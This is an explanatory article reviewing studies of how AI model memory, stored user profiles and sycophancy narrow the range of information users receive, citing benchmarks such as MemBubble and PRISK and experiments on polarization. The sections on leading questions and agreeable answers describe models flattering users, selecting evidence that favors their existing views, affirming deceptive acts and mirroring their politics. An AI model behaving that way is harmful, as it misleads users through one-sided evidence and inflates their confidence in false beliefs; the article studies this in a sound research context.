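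Tan and colleagues measured how memory affects the range of answers by sampling ten answers to each question, sorting them into kinds and computing the entropy. Suppose an assistant without memory answers the shopkeeper's question about the vote ten times, putting cost first in four answers, travel times in three, air quality in two and shops in one. The entropy is 1.85 bits, equivalent to 3.6 equally common kinds of answer. With the note about the shop in memory, the assistant puts shops first in eight answers and cost in two. The entropy falls to 0.72 bits, or 1.65 equally common kinds.

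MemBubble consists of 1,000 such tests, built from real conversations between people and chatbots in 35 languages. Tan and colleagues used language models to find a preference in each conversation and write a question in the same category but about a different situation. For example, one user might prefer Python for small programs that run on Amazon's servers. The test question would ask which programming language to use for some other purpose, where Python is a reasonable answer but not the only one. They kept a question only if five trial answers without memory had an entropy above 1.4 bits. They then hid the original conversation among unrelated ones, creating histories that averaged about 38 conversations each.

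Six models answered the questions under seven conditions. In one, they received only the question, and in another they also received the full conversation history. The other five conditions used memory systems. NaiveRAG, the simplest, fetches the five past conversations that most resemble the question and leaves their wording unchanged. The other four systems process the history first. mem0 extracts short facts, A-Mem writes linked notes, MemoryBank keeps summaries and a portrait of the user alongside the conversations, and MemoryOS sorts material into short-term, medium-term and long-term stores.

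| What the model receives with the question | Mean entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 | 2.28 | – |
| Full history | 1.19 | 2.28 | +2.4% |
| Items from MemoryOS | 0.92 | 1.89 | −21.8% |
| Conversations from NaiveRAG | 0.90 | 1.87 | −22.8% |
| Items from MemoryBank | 0.71 | 1.63 | −39.6% |
| Items from A-Mem | 0.70 | 1.62 | −39.9% |
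| Items from mem0 | 0.61 | 1.53 | −46.7% |

The first two columns of figures average the six models' entropies, and the last averages their percentage changes. Across the five memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower than without memory. All ten answers were of the same kind in about a third of the tests with memory and about 6% of the tests without it. All six models gave less varied answers with every memory system. Neither a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random) nor a request for unusual answers eliminated the difference.

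The effect of the full history varied more across models than its average suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.33 bits of variety when it received the full history, as much as it lost with NaiveRAG, while GLM-5.3-flash gained 0.22 bits. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least with memory, but it also started with the least variety, at 0.76 bits when it received the question alone.

In one test, a French-speaking user had called the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny a genius, and the prompt was "Name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event." Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in seven of ten answers and three other musicians once each. With the user's full history, it named Ma six times and three others, none of them Metheny. With four of the memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times, and with MemoryOS nine times. The answers also got worse. With NaiveRAG,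 four of the ten put Metheny, an American, next to the word "France".

### Why memory narrows the answers

The full history contained all the information available to the memory systems, yet it didn't change the average variety of answers. The preference alone therefore can't explain the loss of variety, and the way the systems processed it must matter.

Retrieval is one likely cause. The question about a musician resembles the conversation about Metheny more than the others, so a search for similar text returns that conversation and few of the others. The model then receives a question about musicians next to a remark about one musician. Tan and colleagues found that the effect shrank when they added more unrelated conversations to the history. Four memory systems reduced the number of different answers (out of ten) by 1.24 to 1.39 with no unrelated conversations, and by 0.40 to 0.93 with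 up to 100.

Extraction may add to the loss by removing the context of a remark. "Prefers Python for small programs on Amazon's servers" could become "prefers Python", which seems to apply to any programming task. NaiveRAG, which does no extraction, lost about half as much entropy as mem0. But extraction doesn't always make the loss worse. MemoryOS also condenses what users say, and it lost slightly less than NaiveRAG, perhaps because it also supplies stretches of the original dialogue.

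A possible, less flattering explanation is that the full history preserves variety because models overlook one remark about a guitarist among dozens of conversations and so hardly personalize their answers. If so, a model that read long histories more carefully might lose the variety too. Tan and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research.

Other tests suggest that models rely too heavily on the notes they retrieve from memory. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 questions written for 20 users with long conversation histories, including questions unrelated to the user's interests. The memory systems still retrieved many notes for those questions, most of them only distantly related. Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each piece of the input feeds into the next word. Per word, the models gave more than twice as much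 attention to the notes as to the question. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but the answers were also consistent with too much reliance on the notes. On a combined score for avoiding irrelevant, repetitive and sycophantic answers, the models did between 26.2% and 61.1% worse with memory than without it.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the last step of the pipeline by giving models a question and one stored preference. The models had to decide whether the preference should dominate the answer, support it, or play no part. For example, a preference for music with a strong rhythm should play no part when the user wants audio to fall asleep to. When the preference was irrelevant, people ignored it 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even with instructions to check whether it applied.

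Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but their figures don't show a clear trend, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored the lowest. They also found that words in a stored preference made related words more likely in the answer. When a user wanted a gift for a cat, a preference with words like "lively" and "reunion" pulled the answer toward a party-like style.

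### Narrowing or good tailoring

None of this proves that users lose anything from narrower answers. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas doesn't want steak, so an assistant that leaves it out has lowered the entropy of its answers for a good reason. MemBubble tries to avoid such cases by moving each question to a new situation, but Tan and colleagues concede that people could still disagree about whether a preference applies.

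Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tackled the problem by asking which of the missing options would have helped the user. Their test, PRISK, pairs 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They first pooled the models' answers to each request into a set V of about 20 options. They then used a language model to mark the subset A that would be useful to each user. If C is the set of options in a particular answer, the three measures are:

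coverage = |C| / |V|

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

relative coverage = |C with personal information| / |C without it|

The vertical bars mean the number of options in a set, and C ∩ A is the set of useful options in the answer. Suppose the parent of the child with asthma asks how to cope with the tram's construction, and 10 of the 20 options would be useful to this family. An assistant without personal information lists 12 options, 8 of them useful, so its coverage is 0.6 and its recall is 0.8. A personalized assistant would tailor this answer well by dropping only the four useless options, because recall would stay at 0.8 even though coverage would fall to 0.4 and relative coverage would be 0.67. If it listed six options, five of them useful, recall would fall to 0.5 and the parent would miss three useful options that the first assistant listed.

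Wang and colleagues ran the test on 13 models under four conditions: no personal information, a profile, retrieved memories, and both a profile and memories. The profile listed ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. The memories were invented conversations that fitted the profile but didn't answer the question.

| Personal information | Useful-item recall, average of 13 models | Lowest and highest model |
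|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 71% and 87% |
| Retrieved memories | 55% | 37% and 85% |
| Profile | 43% | 34% and 53% |
| Both | 40% | 22% and 51% |

Given both a profile and memories, the models left out about half of the useful options they would otherwise have included. The profile caused more of these omissions than the memories did. GPT-5.4 mini's score, for instance, fell only from 86.5% to 85.1% with memories alone, but to 46.9% with a profile.

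This matters for current products because a user summary, like the one ChatGPT now maintains, resembles a profile as much as a set of retrieved conversations. If the model receives the summary with most questions, the larger loss may be the more relevant one.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a sample of 800 results and estimated the effect on recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.055 for the profile and 0.025 for memory. The averages in the table imply much larger drops of 0.38 and 0.26.

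On useful-item recall, an answer that explains five good options in detail scores lower than one that lists ten in a line each, although many people would prefer the first. The measure counts a slightly useful option as much as a vital one, and it misses good ideas that no model produced. Six people who checked the lists of useful options agreed with the AI's choices about 84% of the time, so the lists are reasonable but not exact.

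Wang and colleagues also compared how often a model left out a useful option for users with a certain attribute, such as being female, and for everyone else. The rates differed by gender, age and physical health, often along stereotyped lines. Because attributes such as age and health tend to go together, these differences don't show which attribute caused an omission. But they suggest that models sort users into rough types, as in the earlier case where two residents heard only about cost and two only about air.

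### From repeated answers to a person's information diet

People rarely ask the same question ten times, so the entropy in MemBubble measures only how predictable a single answer was. If the shopkeeper asks about trams, tax and a sore knee, the answers will cover three subjects however predictable each one is. Memory narrows the shopkeeper's information diet if it makes the answers to many different questions bring up the same few things.

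Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring that. For each of a user's interests, they wrote a range of different questions and scored how much the answers varied, as 1 minus their average embedding similarity. GPT-4o mini scored 0.72 without memory and between 0.54 and 0.63 with the four memory systems they tried, which included simple retrieval. Answers to different questions were more alike with memory, though perhaps partly because of repeated phrases. If every answer opens with "Since you love hiking", the similarity rises even when the advice is different.

 

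Tan and colleagues measured the 34.1% loss in MemBubble on questions chosen to have several good answers and a related stored preference, so it isn't an average for everyday use either. They tested published memory systems, not the ones inside ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Their histories also mixed one person's conversation with those of strangers. A real admirer of Metheny would probably mention jazz often, which might make the system favor Metheny more or give it more musicians to choose from.

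PRISK has a similar complication. It fetched memories only when a preliminary check found that the question called for them, whereas models in the profile condition were always given the profile. This may partly explain why memories did less damage than profiles did.

Using an AI judge to group the answers is a smaller worry. Tan and colleagues had two people independently group 100 sets of answers, then measured agreement between the groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was 0.84 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.79 between the judge and each of them.

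A larger limitation is that MemBubble pairs each question with a single history, so it can't show whether different users' answers become more alike. The Metheny example suggests they may become less alike. Suppose four people with different favorite musicians ask the question about the diplomatic event. Without memory, each has the same 70% chance of getting Yo-Yo Ma. Within-user entropy is 1.36 bits and between-user entropy is zero, so pooled entropy is also 1.36 bits. If memory makes the assistant name each person's favorite every time, within-user entropy falls to zero, while between-user and pooled entropy both rise to 2 bits. The group then gets a wider range of answers, even though each person always gets the same one. If the assistant instead tailors its answers to age or gender, the group's range grows much less.

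These tests also stop after one pass through the pipeline. In real use, each answer joins the history H, and the writing step may store it. A user who gets Metheny as an answer may ask a follow-up question about him, which could make the system more likely to name him again. The user may instead ask for someone else, and the system may store that request. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that tests with fixed histories can't show which happens more often.

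There is even less evidence about news. In April 2026, Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and sources that chatbots present. None of the studies discussed here follows real users' information diets over months, either. Researchers may be able to use a change in Claude's settings to study these effects. On Anthropic's plans for teams and companies, memory is now on by default for most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, and off by default for older ones. Researchers could compare organizations that joined just before and just after that date, if their members agreed to share what they asked and what they read.

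## Leading questions and agreeable answers

An information diet can also narrow within a single conversation, without any stored memory. Suppose the shopkeeper on the tram route asks, "How badly will the tram hurt small shops?" The wording reveals a leaning, and the assistant answers by describing lost parking, road closures and shops that failed during construction in other cities. The shopkeeper hadn't thought about road closures, so he next asks how many customers shops lose during them. The assistant still has the first question and its own answer in its input, and it describes more harms. After four questions, the shopkeeper has read a lot about construction and nothing about travel times, air quality or the customers a tram might bring once it is running.

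The shopkeeper contributed to this loop through selective exposure, by first asking only about harm. The assistant may have added to it through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. But a list of harms is also an accurate reply to someone who asks about harms, so a one-sided answer doesn't prove sycophancy.

### How beliefs get into questions

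People often put their beliefs into a search without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the search terms leaned one way. The direction of the lean correlated weakly with people's earlier beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

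To test whether the wording matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly gave people one of two opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". After the two groups read their Google results, their beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In a follow-up test, people with different search terms for caffeine all saw the same results, and their beliefs didn't differ. So the search results, rather than typing a slanted phrase, had changed people's minds.

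The same thing happened when 774 people read ChatGPT's answers instead. Opposite queries about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy left people's views about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. These experiments gave everyone a slanted query, whereas most people in the first study wrote a fairly neutral one, so the average effect in ordinary use is presumably smaller.

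### How researchers measure sycophancy

To judge whether an answer is too agreeable, researchers need a baseline, which for factual questions can be the correct answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on questions with known answers, first without a user opinion, then with a correct one, and then with an incorrect one. The researchers worded each opinion in 21 ways. Models followed the opinion most readily when the user presented it as shared with the model ("we think"), and least readily when the user attributed it to another AI.

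Many questions have no agreed answer, so other researchers test for sycophancy by keeping a prompt's content the same and changing only its form. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared yes/no questions with statements on the same subject. Across GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The score rose again when the user wrote "I believe", and was highest with "I am convinced". This pattern is more reliable than the exact scores, which depended heavily on which AI judge did the scoring. If an agreeable answer makes a user more certain, the next answer may be even more agreeable.

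A third standard is what other people would say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the 2025 preprint, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. This shows that the amount of agreement matters, but comparing two assistants can't show whether either is better or worse than no assistant.

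### How true statements can mislead

A sycophantic answer need not contain any falsehoods. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in which evidence a person gets to see. Let d be a piece of evidence and h* the user's current hypothesis. An unbiased source draws its evidence from

p(d | true process)

while a sycophantic assistant draws from

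p(d | h*)

It picks examples that would be typical if the user were right.

Suppose the accountant thinks there is a 60% chance that the tram will pay for itself, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Three quarters of the relevant facts are encouraging if it will, but only a quarter are if it won't. Each encouraging fact should therefore triple the odds, and each discouraging one should divide them by three. In fact, the tram will lose money. Given four facts from an unbiased source, the accountant would typically see one encouraging fact and three discouraging ones, and the estimate would fall to 14%. An assistant that chose four facts as if the accountant were right would typically supply three encouraging ones and one discouraging one. Every fact would be true and the arithmetic would be correct, but the estimate would rise to 93% because the accountant treated the facts as a fair sample.

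Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle in which people try to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule had to deal with examples that contradicted their guesses, while people with a sycophantic assistant did not. Among the 105 people who used GPT without special instructions, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first round and the third. The changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points, which means many people must have become less confident.

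United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of the same loop over many turns. A user shares a hunch, the assistant agrees, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant agrees again. In the model, even a user who updates perfectly on the evidence can spiral into a false belief.

In the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, users who know that an assistant flatters them can only partly protect themselves. They can correct for the predictable bias in its advice, but flattery also makes the advice depend less on the facts, so they learn less from it. Users who underestimate the bias mistake it for information, and their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs.

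### Conversation compared with a list of links

In an early experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people ask more slanted questions in a conversation than in a search box. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt relief or federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and write a short essay. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a GPT-4 assistant, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, with 18 in favor, 20 against and 9 neutral, and the researchers instructed the assistant to stay neutral.

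In a second experiment, 148 more people used an opinionated assistant that either agreed or disagreed with their existing view. Each version retrieved only neutral documents and those on its own side, and was also instructed to slant its answers. Sharma and colleagues compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral assistant.

| Average result | Search page | Neutral assistant | Agreeing assistant | Disagreeing assistant |
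|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of questions toward own view | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Slant of essay toward own view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift further toward own view (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with an article on own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

The slant is the percentage of a person's questions, or of their essay's sentences, that favored their earlier view, minus the percentage that opposed it. The last row compares how much people agreed, after the search, with two new articles, one on each side.

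People slanted their questions more in conversation than on the search page, but participants asked only three or four questions each, so the gap of 14 percentage points is about half a question per person. People using the search page could also be selective about which articles they opened. They opened an average of 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, which the measure of slanted questions doesn't count. Links under the assistant's answers made little difference, perhaps because people clicked on fewer than one per session.

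Compared with the search page, the neutral assistant didn't change users' attitudes or essays. But afterwards its users were more inclined to agree with an article that supported their view and reject one that opposed it. This could make their later reading more one-sided, even though their opinions had not changed yet.

People who used the agreeing assistant asked much more slanted questions. One, for example, asked it for arguments in favor of sanctuary cities. Their attitudes moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, although the difference from the neutral assistant fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). They also rated the agreeing assistant as hardly more biased than the neutral one. Sharma and colleagues reused the neutral group from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to the neutral and opinionated assistants, so some of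 these differences could reflect who took part.

The disagreeing assistant made people's essays more balanced but had almost no effect on their questions or attitudes. Simply reversing the assistant's slant therefore doesn't undo the loop, at least in a session of about twenty minutes.

### When the assistant has a history to agree with

If sycophancy depends on wording, people can avoid much of it by asking neutral questions. A stored profile could remove that protection, because the assistant would have information about the user's leanings however neutral the question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average history was about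 34,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. An AI judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters about four times in five.

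The models gave this advice with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile that an AI had extracted from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversations | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
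| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile raised sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from. MemBubble and PRISK also found that processed memories or profiles narrowed answers more than the material they came from or resembled. Jain and colleagues gave the models the profile along with a request to personalize, and they suggest that the request may have mattered more than the facts about the student.

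In a fourth condition, the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations, written by ChatGPT and as long as the student's own, mostly about facts and writing tasks. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, although these conversations contained nothing about the student to mirror. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the increase was close to that from the student's own conversations. A long input may make some models worse at giving criticism. The Llama figures are less reliable because it often produced nonsense with long inputs, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

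Political mirroring did depend on what the model could infer about the user. Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without access to the student's conversations, and students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. The conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, compared with when it had inferred nothing. Claude described the politics of 45% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT 4.1 Mini 71%, though few of the students' conversations concerned politics. Jain and colleagues did not test political mirroring with stored profiles, which had the larger effect on advice.

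*AI Pandering* (2026) found stronger mirroring in ordinary conversations. For this audit, other language models played users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without ever naming their ideology. The chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, most with extreme and confrontational users. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims with different users, and recommended separate sets of news sources to liberals and conservatives. These recommendations could affect what people read afterward. But simulated users may show their politics more plainly than real ones do, and the audit can't show whether such answers change anyone's mind.

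### Thirty decisions and 1,500 people

The largest experiment on that question contradicts the simple version of the loop. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. Some tasks had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on people's preferences or morals, such as deciding how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the choices involved real money.

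Participants first read about the task and stated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide on their own, talk to an ordinary assistant, or talk to a more sycophantic one. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each conversation lasted two and a half to four minutes and started with an editable, ready-made message that described the task and the participant's leaning.

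The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices and used a language model to record which ones came up in each conversation. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Of the considerations raised, 62% supported the leaning. The assistant also tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks.

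Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as a difference between two averages:

polarization = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

In the task with the stranger, people "lean up" if they expect to give a substantial amount. Polarization is the difference between the average amounts given by people who lean up and people who lean down. For example, if those averages are $1.50 and $0.50, polarization is $1. If conversations change them to $1.40 and $0.60, it falls to $0.80. To combine the tasks, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices among people who decided on their own. Polarization among those people was 1.03 standard deviations.

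| Assistant | Change for people leaning up | Change for people leaning down | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

After talking to the ordinary assistant, people with opposite leanings made choices that were about a fifth closer together. The more sycophantic assistant removed most of this effect, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been on their own (its change of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero).

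Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 84.7% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, but 82.3% also predicted that it would increase polarization. Only six predicted the actual result, that the assistant would reduce polarization but sycophancy would make the reduction smaller.

The effect was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks, and significantly so in ten. The only marginally significant increase was in a task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The results didn't differ reliably between moral and nonmoral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

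Part of the reduction may be a statistical artifact. Three tasks offered only two options, and people who already favored one could only keep that view or switch, so even random changes of mind would bring the two groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall reduction shrank from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. Random changes also can't explain why the ordinary assistant improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with correct answers.

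### Why a slanted answer can still broaden someone's view

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the assistant also raised points people had overlooked. A mix of 62% supportive and 38% opposing arguments has an entropy of 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two sides. Even the more sycophantic assistant's mix, which was 77% supportive, had an entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as the slanted video lists that barely changed opinions in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

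Suppose the shopkeeper already knows four arguments against the tram and one in favor. The assistant lists five against and three in favor, and the shopkeeper already knew three of those against but none of those in favor. The shopkeeper now knows six arguments against and four in favor, so the share against has fallen from 80% to 60%, even though most of the arguments the assistant listed opposed the tram. How much an answer widens a person's view therefore depends on which arguments the person didn't already know. If the assistant had listed only the five arguments against, the share against would have risen to 86%.

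The rest of the evidence fits this account. Polarization fell less in tasks where the assistant supplied a higher share of supportive arguments, and that share predicted the result better than flattery or agreeable language. The reduction also seemed larger among people who at first misunderstood part of the task, and so perhaps had more to learn, but that difference could be due to chance.

### When agreement makes people more extreme

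An assistant that is sycophantic enough can push people further in the political direction they already lean. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal health care. Short conversations with chatbots that validated people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People nonetheless saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

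The study's design reduces the apparent conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann. According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), the first two experiments included a chatbot without special instructions and a comparison group that talked about cats and dogs. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. The chatbots that polarized people had been told to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. So neither team found that an ordinary assistant pushed people with opposite views further apart.

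In the third experiment, some sycophantic chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the participant. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, and validation was the main reason participants enjoyed the conversation. This agrees with the finding from the 30 tasks that the selection of arguments matters more than flattery. It also suggests that an assistant could stop complimenting people and still make their views more extreme.

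The subject probably matters too. Few people have strong feelings about how to estimate a tax bill, so a new argument can easily change their answer. Many Americans have held opinions about gun control for years and have already heard the main counterarguments, so an assistant has less to add. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when a question touches on people's identity or self-image.

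People can also become more confident without making more extreme choices. In the 30 tasks, the more sycophantic assistant made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but seemed to improve their accuracy less. In tasks with correct answers, the ordinary assistant raised certainty by 0.14 standard deviations, but people also became more accurate. Researchers who measured only people's choices would miss any overconfidence.

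People may also choose assistants that agree with them. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic assistant as slightly less useful and enjoyable than an ordinary one. Both findings could hold if people like some agreement but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent participants' opening messages to 54 other models. All of them gave more supportive than opposing arguments, with no clear trend toward more sycophancy since 2024.

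### What nobody has tested yet

None of these experiments tested months of use with memory. Rathje and colleagues used brief conversations, and Conlon and Schwardmann's session took about an hour. The reduction in polarization was similar in the first five tasks and the last five, but each task covered a new topic. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real use but measured the models' answers, not changes in the students' opinions. The longest experiment on people is probably *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, but it concerned close relationships rather than the range of information people encounter.

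Longer use could change the result if the benefit comes from arguments people haven't heard. In the first conversation about the tram, the shopkeeper may learn three points in its favor. By the tenth, the assistant may have no important new points to add, but it would still lean toward the shopkeeper's view, and a stored profile might strengthen that lean. But someone who asks about a different subject every day would keep finding points they had overlooked, much as the participants did in the 30 tasks.

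## Why different models give similar answers

If the shopkeeper suspects that an assistant has given a one-sided account of the tram, he or she can ask another company's assistant, but that helps only if the second assistant answers differently. A single model's answers are alike because they come from the same parameters. Each company trains its own model, however, and separately trained models need not agree on questions that have many good answers.

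Researchers have suggested four reasons why they might agree anyway:

1. Developers train their base models on much of the same text.
2. They train new models on text that other models wrote.
3. They use similar data about which answers people prefer.
4. Post-training favors typical answers over less typical ones that are just as good.

Researchers also disagree about how similar the answers are in the first place.

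### Fifty answers to each question

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 questions with no single right answer from people's conversations with a chatbot. They asked more than 70 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and describe 25 of the models in detail. For each model and question, they averaged the embedding similarity between the 50 answers, where 1 is the highest score. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

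Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each question, which came from about eight different models on average.

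In their best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time". On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues note, for comparison, that answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too easy to exceed. An answer about the tram's cost and one about its noise make different points, but they will score far above 0.2 whoever writes them, because both are about trams, in the same language and at a similar length.

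A fairer comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers of 43 models and sorted them by idea in two ways. For 15 questions, a language model labeled the main idea of each answer. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. For 50 questions, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. Pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. So two answers can score above 0.8 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief.

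Some excess similarity remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the 79% describes averages over sets of answers rather than individual pairs, and the 61.2% may as well.

The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If every model had its own distinctive answers, the 50 most similar ones would all come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between these extremes, so the models overlap but still differ.

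The answers about time have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two main groups. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and labeled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some answers gave several metaphors.) In the original researchers' data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. Among the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86, so this correction makes the concentration look stronger. But time is an unusual topic, among the least varied of the twelve they tried.

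People might write about rivers just as often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from AI.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The earlier version described the time metaphors as "just two primary clusters", while the current caption calls them "two visually prominent regions" of a plot. The current version also says that the comparison with unrelated questions is "not a matched baseline". The earlier version concluded that models needed changes in training, but the current one calls training "another crucial component" of a solution, alongside methods that change how a trained model answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had objected that the failure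 of one sampling method doesn't rule out others, and that rewording the prompt alone raised measured variety.

The study still shows that models often repeat themselves and that answers from different companies' models overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a newer set of models and found almost the same average similarity between answers from the same model, 0.805. But the scores don't measure how often two answers make the same point, and they can't show that models are more alike than people are.

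### Are people more varied?

Two other teams did compare models with people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with 22 models on three creativity tests. Participants had to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork, produce a chain of associated words, and name ten unrelated nouns. Because the answers are lists of words or short phrases, a shared writing style affects the similarity scores less than it would in a story or an essay.

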